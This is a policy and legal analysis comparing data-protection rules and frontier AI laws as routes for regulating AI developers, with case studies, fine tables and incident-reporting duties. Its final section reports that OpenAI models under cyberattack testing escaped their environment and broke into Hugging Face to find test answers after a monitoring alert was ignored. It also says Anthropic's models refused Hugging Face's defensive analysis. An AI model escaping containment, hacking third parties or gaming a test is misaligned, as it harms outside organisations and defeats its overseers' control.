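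Much of the remaining resistance came from customers' contracts and their caution. A firm that had promised its clients that no AI company would keep their data was bound by that promise, whether or not a statute required it. Some of the caution was sensible, because the 2025 order to preserve OpenAI's logs had not applied to API customers with zero data retention.

Customer pressure reduced Anthropic's ability to see possible misuse, and no data protection rule required it to look for attacks on third parties. Anthropic had begun the cross-request monitoring on its own initiative and accepted a commercial cost for it, but gave up part of it after customers objected and OpenAI offered an alternative. This counts against the indirect route as a way to improve safety, since the developer wanted the stronger precaution and its customers' data obligations helped to weaken it.

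The result may still be an improvement on the position before June, when customers with zero data retention had no monitoring across requests. If they adopt the new system for covered models, they will have some, and alerts will go to people who know the customer's network. Anthropic reports that companies that already watch for insider threats had asked for help monitoring AI agents. Whether the system improves monitoring in practice depends on how many eligible customers switch and how much the automated checks catch.

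## What have regulators and customers obtained from developers so far?

In 2026, business customers got Anthropic to change its retention rule in less than three months. Regulators brought about most of the other changes that AI companies have made under data protection law, but they pursued the companies directly, as controllers, over the companies' own use of people's data. The two best-documented cases in which the law reached a developer through its customers both concern Microsoft, which supplies office software to governments as a processor.

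| Case | Company's role | What changed | Time taken | What it concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy blocks ChatGPT, 2023 | Controller | OpenAI added a fuller privacy notice, ways to object and delete data, and an age gate | About four weeks | Privacy and children's access |
| Italy fines OpenAI, 2024 | Controller | Nothing, since a court annulled the fine | 19 months from the block to the fine | Privacy and breach reporting |
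| Ireland and Meta, 2024–25 | Controller | Meta postponed training on users' posts and added safeguards | 11 months | Privacy, including filters on outputs |
| Ireland and X, 2024 | Controller | X stopped using EU users' posts to train Grok | About a month | Privacy |
| Ireland and AI agents, 2026 | Controller | Several companies dropped plans to train on private messages | Weeks | Privacy |
| European Commission's use of Microsoft 365, 2021–25 | Processor | Microsoft accepted tighter limits on purposes, transfers and disclosures | 16 months from the decision, 50 from the start | Privacy |
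| Dutch assessments of Copilot, 2024–26 | Processor | Microsoft capped its storage of diagnostic data and documented it better | Nine months until no risk was still rated high | Privacy and the accuracy of answers |

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) reports that OpenAI emailed 440 affected users in Italy and confirmed that the exposed data included paying subscribers' names, email addresses, billing details and partial card details. Ten days after the bug, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and ChatGPT became unavailable there.

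In April the Garante offered to lift the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions, nine by Chiara's count, by the end of the month (Garante, *ChatGPT*, 2023). OpenAI had to explain to users and non-users how it trained its models, and let them correct or delete their data and object to its use for training. It had to stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training. It also had to ask Italian users their age, plan how to keep out children under 13, and run an information campaign in the Italian media.

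ChatGPT was available again in Italy by 28 April. DW reported that OpenAI had explained more about how it processed users' data and given them ways to opt out. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*, OpenAI applied the changes across Europe.

This is probably the clearest example of a data protection authority changing a frontier developer's product. The Garante put its demands in writing, and within weeks OpenAI had met most of them, which it had not done before. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) also credits pressure from the authorities with helping to persuade OpenAI to set up in Europe. The Italian block itself is less likely to have had that effect, since OpenAI incorporated its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the order.

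The nine conditions covered what OpenAI told people, what rights it gave them and who could open an account. OpenAI also told the Garante that it trained its models to refuse requests for sensitive information about individuals, which changes how the models behave. Chiara lists this training among the measures OpenAI described in its defence, not among the conditions, so it is unclear whether the block caused it.

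### The fine that a court annulled

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, 1.58 per cent of the company's 2023 turnover, and ordered a six-month publicity campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

The Garante found that OpenAI could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before launching ChatGPT. The early privacy policy was only in English, was hard to find during registration and did not mention training on non-users' data. ChatGPT had no age checks. OpenAI reported the March 2023 breach to the Irish authority, expecting it to tell the other authorities, and never notified the Garante. It also ran the 2023 information campaign without first agreeing the content with the Garante.

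The outcome then depended on which country's regulator was entitled to decide the case. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that processes data across borders normally deals with one lead authority, in the country of its main or only EU establishment. If it has no EU establishment, every national authority can pursue it separately. OpenAI initially had none. The Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI Ireland as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened proceedings for the fine.

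The Garante tried to divide the case. It kept the breaches it considered finished before that date and sent Ireland those it considered ongoing, such as ChatGPT's false statements about people.

On 18 March 2026 a single judge of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. She relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case passes to the new lead authority if the company acquires an EU establishment before a final decision. The Garante argued that the opinion covered only continuing breaches, because it describes the problem as arising "mainly" with them, but the judge answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". She also objected that the Garante's approach would require a court to classify each breach before it knew whether the authority could act. Other national authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to the Irish authority.

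OpenAI raised ten grounds of appeal. The judge accepted the first and did not examine the other nine, so the judgment leaves open whether OpenAI broke the GDPR. The court had suspended the fine a year earlier in return for a guarantee of the full amount. It now cancelled the guarantee, so OpenAI did not have to pay.

Lawyers disagree about what happens to the original complaints. The law firm ADVANT Nctm writes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that the file has only passed to the Irish authority, which will presumably deal with it. Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, doubt that Ireland has any power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment there, which would mean that nobody can punish that conduct.

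The judge clearly thought the case belonged in Ireland, which supports ADVANT Nctm's reading of her intent. But she did not explain how the Irish authority could punish an infringement that had already ended. The unreported leak illustrates the difficulty, because OpenAI's 72 hours for notifying the authorities ran out on 23 March 2023, the day before it incorporated its Irish company.

Christakis and Monga apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has no EU establishment and is under investigation by about a dozen authorities. If DeepSeek opened an Irish office and had it recognised just before one of those authorities issued a fine, that fine would be invalid, as would any others still pending. The Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, as PPC Land notes, and the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to settle the question.

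The day after the ruling, the Cross-Border Data Forum wrote that the Garante's decision had been the only final GDPR decision in Europe on the launch of generative AI. GDPR fines outside AI also have a weak record. Regulators have announced about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines since 2018, and PPC Land, citing the firm Alliance Risk, reports that courts have annulled or companies are contesting nearly 40 per cent of that. In the same month as the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine on Amazon, although it largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law.

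The block itself might survive a similar challenge today. The GDPR lets any national authority take urgent provisional measures on its own territory, even when another country's authority has the lead. These measures can last up to three months, which is longer than OpenAI needed in 2023.

The one-stop-shop rule should also matter less on the indirect route. When a case involves both a controller and its processor, the GDPR's introductory text makes the controller's authority the lead. If patients of the German hospital complained about the booking assistant, a German authority could probably investigate the hospital and question the developer through it, without waiting for the Irish regulator.

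### Ireland's supervision before launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for much of the AI industry because so many technology companies have their European headquarters there. It has issued more in GDPR fines than any other authority, €4.04 billion according to Digital Watch's *GDPR violation reports surge across Europe in 2025, study finds*. PPC Land reports that noyb calculates Ireland has collected only 0.6 per cent of its fines on major companies, with billions still under appeal.

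The Data Protection Commission has supervised AI mainly by talking to companies before they launch a product. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Between 2021 and 2025 it covered about 180 AI products and services from companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

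The deputy commissioner of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) told a conference that AI accounts for a quarter of the DPC's engagements with controllers, and generative AI for 79 per cent of that quarter, or roughly one engagement in five (Linkomies, *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*). The DPC had 1,222 engagements in 2025, 498 of them with multinational technology companies (Arthur Cox, *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*).

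These figures count conversations, and most of those about AI ended in recommendations, which companies can decline. The authority reports significant improvements in legal basis, transparency, data minimisation (using no more data than necessary) and the protection of children. It is describing its own work, but it has little reason to misstate which areas it covered. None of these areas concerns what a model can be used to do.

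Transparency came up most often, in 72 per cent of the supervisors' decisions, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). Some companies had a safety reason for saying little, because criminals who know how a fraud detector works can evade it. The authority accepted that the risk existed but insisted that companies inform people before processing their data. A developer that wanted to keep its misuse classifiers secret could face the same requirement, at least for monitoring it carries out as a controller.

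Two disputes from 2024 better show what the authority can obtain. In June it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, easier objection forms, de-identified data and filters on the model's outputs. In August 2024 the authority asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using its European users' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. X permanently gave up the practice the next month.

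Meta's output filters affect the answers people get from the model. They were meant to stop the model from revealing personal data, and the Cross-Border Data Forum mentions them as one of several safeguards.

The latest result came on 4 December 2026. Several companies had planned to train their models on what AI agents found when connected to people's email and direct messages. The Data Protection Commission told them that this would break the GDPR, and they committed not to do it, according to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). Several also promised not to train on health data and other special categories, but talks on that continue.

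This is good evidence of influence, because the companies dropped an existing plan. The plan would have included messages from anyone who writes to an agent's owner, so dropping it also protected people who had no say. The authority did not name the companies, so outsiders can't check whether they keep the promise. The statement concerns training, and it leaves open what agents might do with access to someone's inbox in later work.

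### The European Commission's contract with Microsoft

The EU's institutions have their own version of the GDPR and their own regulator, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS). In May 2021 the EDPS began investigating the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook, Word and Teams. Microsoft was in the same position as a developer whose model answers a hospital's prompts, though the case was not about AI models.

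The EDPS decided in March 2024 that the Commission had broken data protection law in its use of Microsoft 365 (*European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law*, 2024). The contract did not say clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect, or why. The Commission had not worked out which data went to which companies in which countries, and had not ensured that Microsoft would refuse disclosures that EU law did not allow.

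The EDPS gave the Commission, not Microsoft, until 9 December 2024 to stop data flowing to Microsoft companies and sub-processors in countries without an EU finding of adequate protection, and to bring the rest of its use of Microsoft 365 into compliance. The Commission needed Microsoft's help to do either. Both challenged the decision in court, according to Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance*, but they also renegotiated the contract.

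The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) closed its enforcement case over the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 in July 2025. The Commission's contract with Microsoft now specifies which data Microsoft may process and for what purposes, and binds Microsoft and its sub-processors to the Commission's documented instructions. Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, adds in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365* (2025) that these limits will hold even if Microsoft changes how its services work. Data may be transferred outside Europe only to listed countries.

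The new clause on disclosure is the most interesting one for AI customers. Only EU or member state law can require Microsoft to hand over data processed in the European Economic Area, or to keep a request for them secret. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard agreements also allow for requirements under American law. The German hospital would have no realistic chance of getting the Commission's term by accepting standard terms online. The clause can't cancel an American court order, but it would make Microsoft answerable to the Commission for obeying one.

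Some of the improvement would have happened anyway. In his letter, Wiewiórowski counts Microsoft's completion of its EU Data Boundary in the Commission's favour, but Microsoft built the boundary for its European business customers generally.

The case took more than four years, with the EU's executive as the customer and a regulator ordering it to act. Other EU institutions that buy under the same contract can use the improved terms, according to the EDPS's *European Commission brings use of Microsoft 365 into compliance* (2025), but hospitals can't. The EDPS cautioned that it had examined only certain provisions and had not approved the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 as a whole.

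### The Dutch assessments of Copilot

The Dutch public sector went further and had an AI product assessed. A justice ministry unit called SLM negotiates with large software suppliers for the government, and SURF does so for universities and schools. In 2024 they had the consultancy Privacy Company carry out an impact assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can draw on an organisation's own documents and emails. SLM informed government departments of the work that December in *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024).

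The assessment found four high risks, and SURF advised schools not to use Copilot for now (VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024)). Microsoft therefore stood to lose sales across a country's public sector. It responded with a letter of commitments and set itself a deadline of 4 April 2025 (reproduced in Belghmidi's *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*). Microsoft states in the letter that the aim was to let SLM recommend the product.

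Microsoft's only precise commitment was to keep personal data in its diagnostic records for no more than 18 months, except data it needed for security or legal purposes. It also promised more detail on what these records contain, and help with the format of its answers to people who ask for their data. It promised to discuss an industry standard for the accuracy of what Copilot writes about people, and to look into ways for customers to test Copilot's answers themselves.

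Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) found that by September 2025 none of the risks was still high, two were medium and nine were low. The two medium risks were inaccurate or incomplete personal data in Copilot's answers and the 18-month storage period, which the assessors still considered excessive. Microsoft had delivered what it had offered, but its customers' experts did not think it was enough. SURF now told schools and universities that they could consider limited use, with precautions such as blocking Copilot's access to Bing.

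The updated assessment ran to 217 pages (PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*). A single hospital would struggle to commission anything similar, so smaller customers may only be able to examine a supplier this closely through central buyers such as SLM and SURF. Writing for Microsoft, Kimmijser (2026) says in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that Copilot is the only AI product in the Netherlands to have been through a full assessment. If so, no model developer's own chatbot had been through one there.

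Both medium risks remained after a further review in May 2026. Microsoft maintained that its storage period was lawful and that users should check Copilot's answers because the product only supports decisions.

Of the issues the Dutch customers raised, accuracy was the most closely tied to how the model behaves. A summary that attributes one pupil's misconduct to another is a data protection problem, and better models make fewer such mistakes. But Microsoft's commitments covered information, testing and user guidance. OpenAI, which had trained the models Microsoft ran in Copilot, was not a party to them.

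Privacy Company also saw a risk in Copilot's safety filters. One filter blocks harmful content. Another, the Workplace Harm filter, is meant to stop Copilot from judging employees by their messages, and Microsoft says it developed this filter in talks with works councils, which represent employees. If a university asked Copilot to summarise a harassment complaint and a filter removed the worst message, the summary would misrepresent what someone had done. Privacy Company wanted more information about both filters and options to disable or adjust them, and it gave the lack of these as one reason for the remaining medium ratings.

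The concern is reasonable, and a filter that staff can adjust may well be right for a university handling complaints. But the GDPR's accuracy principle did give customers a reason to ask for weaker safety filters. The Workplace Harm filter is the clearest change in an AI product's behaviour in either Microsoft case, and Microsoft credits it to employees' representatives, not to data protection assessors.

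### Penalties on processors and business associates

The Microsoft cases ended without a penalty on Microsoft. There is also no well-known case of a data protection authority or HHS penalising a frontier developer as a processor or business associate. The Garante and the authorities that sent their files to Dublin treated OpenAI as a controller. A small penalty could have escaped notice, because some European authorities do not name every company they fine, and HHS closes most HIPAA complaints without a published penalty.

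Regulators penalise other suppliers in these roles, but much less often than they penalise the suppliers' customers. Few of HHS's published HIPAA settlements are with business associates. Public lists of GDPR fines seldom separate processors from controllers, so an exact rate for processors is hard to give. The UK's data protection regulator first fined a processor in March 2025, nearly seven years after the GDPR began to apply.

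Four cases show what these suppliers had done wrong.

| Supplier | Penalty | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic Health Care Services, which ran services for nursing homes (HHS, 2016) | $650,000 | A thief took an unencrypted phone holding data on 412 residents |
| CHSPSC, which managed services for a hospital chain (HHS, 2020) | $2.3 million | Hackers took the data of more than six million people, and stayed in the system for months after the FBI had warned the company |
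| Dedalus Biologie, a maker of laboratory software (CNIL, 2022) | €1.5 million | Medical data on nearly 500,000 people leaked online |
| Advanced, a software supplier to Britain's health service (UK regulator, 2025) | £3.07 million | Hackers got in through an account without multi-factor authentication |

All four penalties followed a loss of data that ordinary security measures might have prevented. In the Dedalus case, the CNIL also found that the company had extracted more data than its laboratory customers had asked for when it moved them to different software, which broke the rule that a processor must follow instructions. A developer that trained on a hospital's prompts without permission would be doing something similar on a far larger scale, and the Dedalus case suggests that an authority would be willing to fine it.

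Several things may explain why no such case is known against a frontier developer. Large developers encrypt their data and pay outsiders to attack their systems, so they may have avoided the failures that led to cases against smaller suppliers. Health customers have also sent them large amounts of data for only a few years, and regulators are slow. The hackers broke into Advanced in August 2022, and the regulator fined the company two years and seven months later.

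## What do frontier AI laws require that data protection rules do not?

The suppliers that regulators have fined under data protection law had all failed to protect personal data. Frontier AI laws can apply even when no data have leaked. They require a developer to assess what harm its model could do, including to people who have never used it, and to report serious incidents to a public authority. The EU's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. California's has been in force since January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect at the start of 2027.

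### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from a model's most powerful abilities. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and current frontier models are well above that threshold.

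The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks that providers must address. They include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where an AI acts outside human direction.

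OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed a voluntary code of practice that translates these duties into specific steps. According to Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, signatories assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and continue developing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also tell the Commission how they have used the model themselves, for example to build or test other models. The Act contains little on malicious misuse of AI agents, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, but the code requires extensive measures against it. A developer that hasn't signed must show that it complies in some other way, so the code influences what the Commission expects of everyone.

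The developer still writes the framework that defines which risks are acceptable, subject to the Commission's scrutiny, whereas the legislature decided in the GDPR that a processor may not use a hospital's data for its own purposes.

The Commission's AI Office has enforced these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and, if that isn't enough, evaluate a model with the help of independent experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office's right of access to the model as especially significant because it extends to source code. Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to mitigate a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

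The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build products on other companies' models. The software firm could use it to report that the developer had neglected its safety duties. The firm's processing agreement with the developer gives it no comparable way to raise that complaint.

### American state laws

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's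 control.

SB 53 protects employees who report dangers. Pistillo notes that it also requires a developer's framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, which the AI Act doesn't expressly mention.

A developer that published an undemanding framework and followed it would mostly comply with California's SB 53. But if it broke its own framework, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty. The law therefore lets a public official enforce what would otherwise be a voluntary safety promise.

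New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

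### Federal access before release

The federal government has no equivalent statute. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same month, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, argues that the result works like a licensing system.

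The government has leverage over developers, since it took two frontier models off the market for nearly three weeks, but it is less clear what a developer must do to satisfy it. A hospital can work out its supplier's duties by reading the GDPR, while developers have no published federal standard for when a model is safe enough to release.

### Five hazards under both kinds of rule

A rule provides safety leverage only if it places a duty on the developer, the duty reduces the hazard, and someone can enforce it. In the table, "indirect" means the GDPR's processor duties, HIPAA, the card standard and similar vendor rules, and "direct" means the AI Act and the state laws. The table omits the federal arrangement because it has no published duties to compare.

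| Hazard | Route | Does it bind the developer? | Does the duty reduce the hazard? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights | Indirect | Yes, if it handles customers' data | Partly, where weights and customers' data share systems | Regulators and customers, to protect the data |
| | Direct | Yes | Yes | The Commission and state attorneys general |
| Dangerous abilities | Indirect | No | No | Nobody |
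| | Direct | Yes | Yes in the EU; in the states, as far as the developer's own framework goes | The Commission and state attorneys general |
| Misuse by customers | Indirect | Yes, to keep data secure | Only misuse that threatens customers' data | Regulators and customers |
| | Direct | Yes | Yes for large-scale harm, but not for most small frauds | The Commission and state attorneys general |
| Harmful behaviour by agents | Indirect | Yes, when an agent handles customers' data | Only harm to that data | Regulators and customers |
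| | Direct | Yes, though its reach during testing is disputed | Yes for large-scale harm | The Commission and state attorneys general |
| Risky internal use | Indirect | Not unless customers' data are involved | No | Nobody, unless customers' data are involved |
| | Direct | Yes in California; disputed under the AI Act | Yes for catastrophic risks | California's attorney general, and the Commission if the Act applies |

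The data protection rules that reach developers through their customers come closest to frontier AI laws on misuse and agents, where the same weakness can endanger both the customer and unrelated people. If a thief uses the software firm's stolen credentials to write malware, the firm and the developer both have reason to stop the thief, because the credentials may also give access to patients' conversations.

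Frontier AI laws also have gaps. They focus on large-scale harm, so if an assistant confused two patients and sent one the other's test results, the mistake would fall below most of their thresholds. The GDPR and HIPAA would cover it. Gardhouse and colleagues find the AI Act weak on privacy when agents carry personal data between settings, such as from someone's private messages into their work.

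Some of what the direct rules require was already company policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published thresholds for dangerous abilities before SB 53 or the code applied. For those companies, the laws mainly make it harder to drop the policies later.

### Where the duties overlap

Frontier AI laws and data protection rules overlap most on security. The machines that answer the German patient's message also hold the model's weights, so keeping intruders away from the prompts on those machines also helps protect the model. But an unreleased model may be on research systems that never receive a customer's message. A developer that protects customers' logs thoroughly could therefore comply with Article 32 of the GDPR even if its research systems are poorly secured.

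The overlap grows if the weights contain personal data. A thief who copied such a model would also have the data, so the security duty in Article 32 would cover the weights. The developer of a general model would have this duty as the controller of its training data, whoever its customers were. For a version fine-tuned on the German hospital's old transcripts, the duty would reach the developer through the hospital.

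Frontier AI laws and data protection rules both require incident reports, but for different events. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the AI Act requires the model's provider to report, not only the organisation that suffered the incident. The firm adds that NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, sets its own deadlines for the organisations it covers.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
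|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The controller to its authority; a processor to the controller | A breach affecting personal data | 72 hours where feasible for the controller; without undue delay for the processor |
| HIPAA | A business associate to its customer | A breach of unsecured health information | 60 days at most |
| NIS2 | An organisation in scope that suffers the incident | A significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report in a month |
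| AI Act | The developer to the AI Office | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code, depending on the harm |
| SB 53 | The developer to California's Office of Emergency Services | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | The developer to New York | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |

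A single event could trigger several of these reports. Suppose an agent running on a developer's model deleted a hospital's records and patients came to serious harm. The hospital would report the loss of data to its data protection authority, which wants to protect these patients. The developer would report the harm to the AI Office, which needs to know whether the model could do the same in another hospital. The Commission has published a form for developers' reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

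Audits under the two kinds of law have less in common. A customer's audit under the GDPR, or an assessor's certification, checks how the developer stores and protects data. The AI Office can test what the model can do, and Illinois will require outside safety audits. A developer could pass every security audit its customers commissioned while selling a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon. Still, a safety auditor would probably look at some of the same evidence as a security auditor, such as access logs.

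Data protection and frontier AI rules overlap on access control mostly in practice, because the same login system can restrict who reads a hospital's prompts and who copies a model's weights. The GDPR and HIPAA require the first restriction, and the code of practice expects the second, which should also apply to the developer's own staff. Data protection law doesn't limit who may buy a dangerous model, but frontier rules give its developer a reason to restrict who may use it, as Anthropic does by offering its Mythos models only to approved organisations.

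### What a violation could cost

The table gives the highest fine that a hypothetical developer with a worldwide annual turnover of €30 billion could face under each rule, and how long the developer would take to earn that amount.

| Rule | Ceiling | Maximum for this developer | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, lower tier | 2 per cent of turnover or €10 million, whichever is higher | €600 million | About 7 days |
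| GDPR, higher tier | 4 per cent or €20 million, whichever is higher | €1.2 billion | About 15 days |
| AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3 per cent or €15 million, whichever is higher | €900 million | About 11 days |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | About a quarter of an hour |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The same | Under an hour |
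| HIPAA, worst category | $2,134,831 a year for identical violations | The same | About half an hour |

The GDPR's lower tier of fines covers most failures by a processor, so this developer would normally face fines of up to €600 million through the indirect route and up to €900 million under the AI Act. That difference is small compared with the gap between any of the European fines and the American ones. Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, mentions AI Act fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover, but those apply to prohibited uses of AI, such as harmful manipulation, not to breaches of the rules on general-purpose models.

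Under *Article 101* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can also fine a developer for withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to its model. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and it must share its preliminary findings with the developer and hear its response before imposing a fine. It also takes into account commitments the developer made under the code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

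A violation in the United States could cost a developer more than the small penalties suggest, because each broken promise in a framework might count as a separate violation and a public case could worry customers. Even so, a $1 million fine is unlikely to persuade a developer to delay a model that earns it more than $1 million an hour. A European order to withdraw the model would cost the developer far more than any fine in the table.

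### The July 2026 break-in

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. It had meant to keep the test inside a closed environment, but the models reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

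The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* dates the escape to around 9 July and the intrusion at Hugging Face to between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI staff found evidence in their own logs that weekend, and the company told Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI later said the models had also entered four accounts on four other services.

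The operation was larger than it first appeared. Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to an independent review by the research institute METR, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. In late May, an internal team saw models in testing reach the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on duty let the test continue.

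Anthropic has reported incidents similar to OpenAI's. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Its later report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four such cases. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

### Who owed a notice under the GDPR?

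If the intruders reached personal data covered by the GDPR, the duty to report fell on Hugging Face. HSF Kramer explains that the GDPR defines a breach by the security failure and its consequences, so it makes no difference that the attacker was not human. Hugging Face did not have to notify an authority if the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If it did have to, it could supply details later.

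Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. It had told law enforcement, but the disclosure does not mention a data protection authority. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that the company said it had informed both after an earlier incident. This time, Hugging Face may have found no personal data among what the intruders reached, or may not yet have notified an authority, so the omission isn't evidence that it broke the notification rule.

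The owners of the four other accounts had to make the same assessment for their own data.

OpenAI was not a processor for Hugging Face, because it was not working on Hugging Face's behalf. It owed its own customers a notice only if the models had also exposed those customers' data while leaving OpenAI's systems. HSF Kramer describes the OpenAI systems that the models passed through as internal research systems.

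If the models copied personal data from Hugging Face, OpenAI was probably the controller of those copies, because it chose to run the test and the models took the data to complete it. OpenAI could argue that it neither instructed nor foresaw the intrusion, but this argument seems weak because it would leave nobody responsible for the copies. No court appears to have ruled on the question. If OpenAI had no legal basis for holding the data, it could face the GDPR's higher tier of fines.

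No data protection authority is known to have opened a case over the July incident. After a cyberattack, authorities often fine the organisation that the attacker broke into. EDPB's *Health data breach* reports that the CNIL fined a private hospital in the Loire €500,000 in September 2026 after an attacker accessed the data of 524,867 patients. If an authority investigated the July incident, it might start with Hugging Face's security.

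Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's. The models' safeguards refused much of the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model on its own servers, so the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left the company. If Anthropic's models had accepted the work, Anthropic would have become a processor of any personal data in the logs.

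### Does the AI Act cover a test?

The AI Act fits the hazard much better because it covers loss of control and cyber offence. Whether it covers the July test is disputed. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes research, testing and development of AI systems or models before the provider places them on the market or puts them into service. Article 2(6) separately excludes models built and used solely for scientific research. The Act's stated reason, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, is to avoid undermining research and development.

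In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty because the test was internal and the model unreleased. He considers the gap structural, since developers run their most demanding tests before release. He points out that independent aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified aircraft, and he wants the Commission to clarify how developers should report serious incidents from such tests.

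Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that its drafters never anticipated agents escaping from tests. The Commission interprets the Act more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but arguing that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market. Euronews reported that Hugging Face operates globally and that the incident affected customers in the EU.

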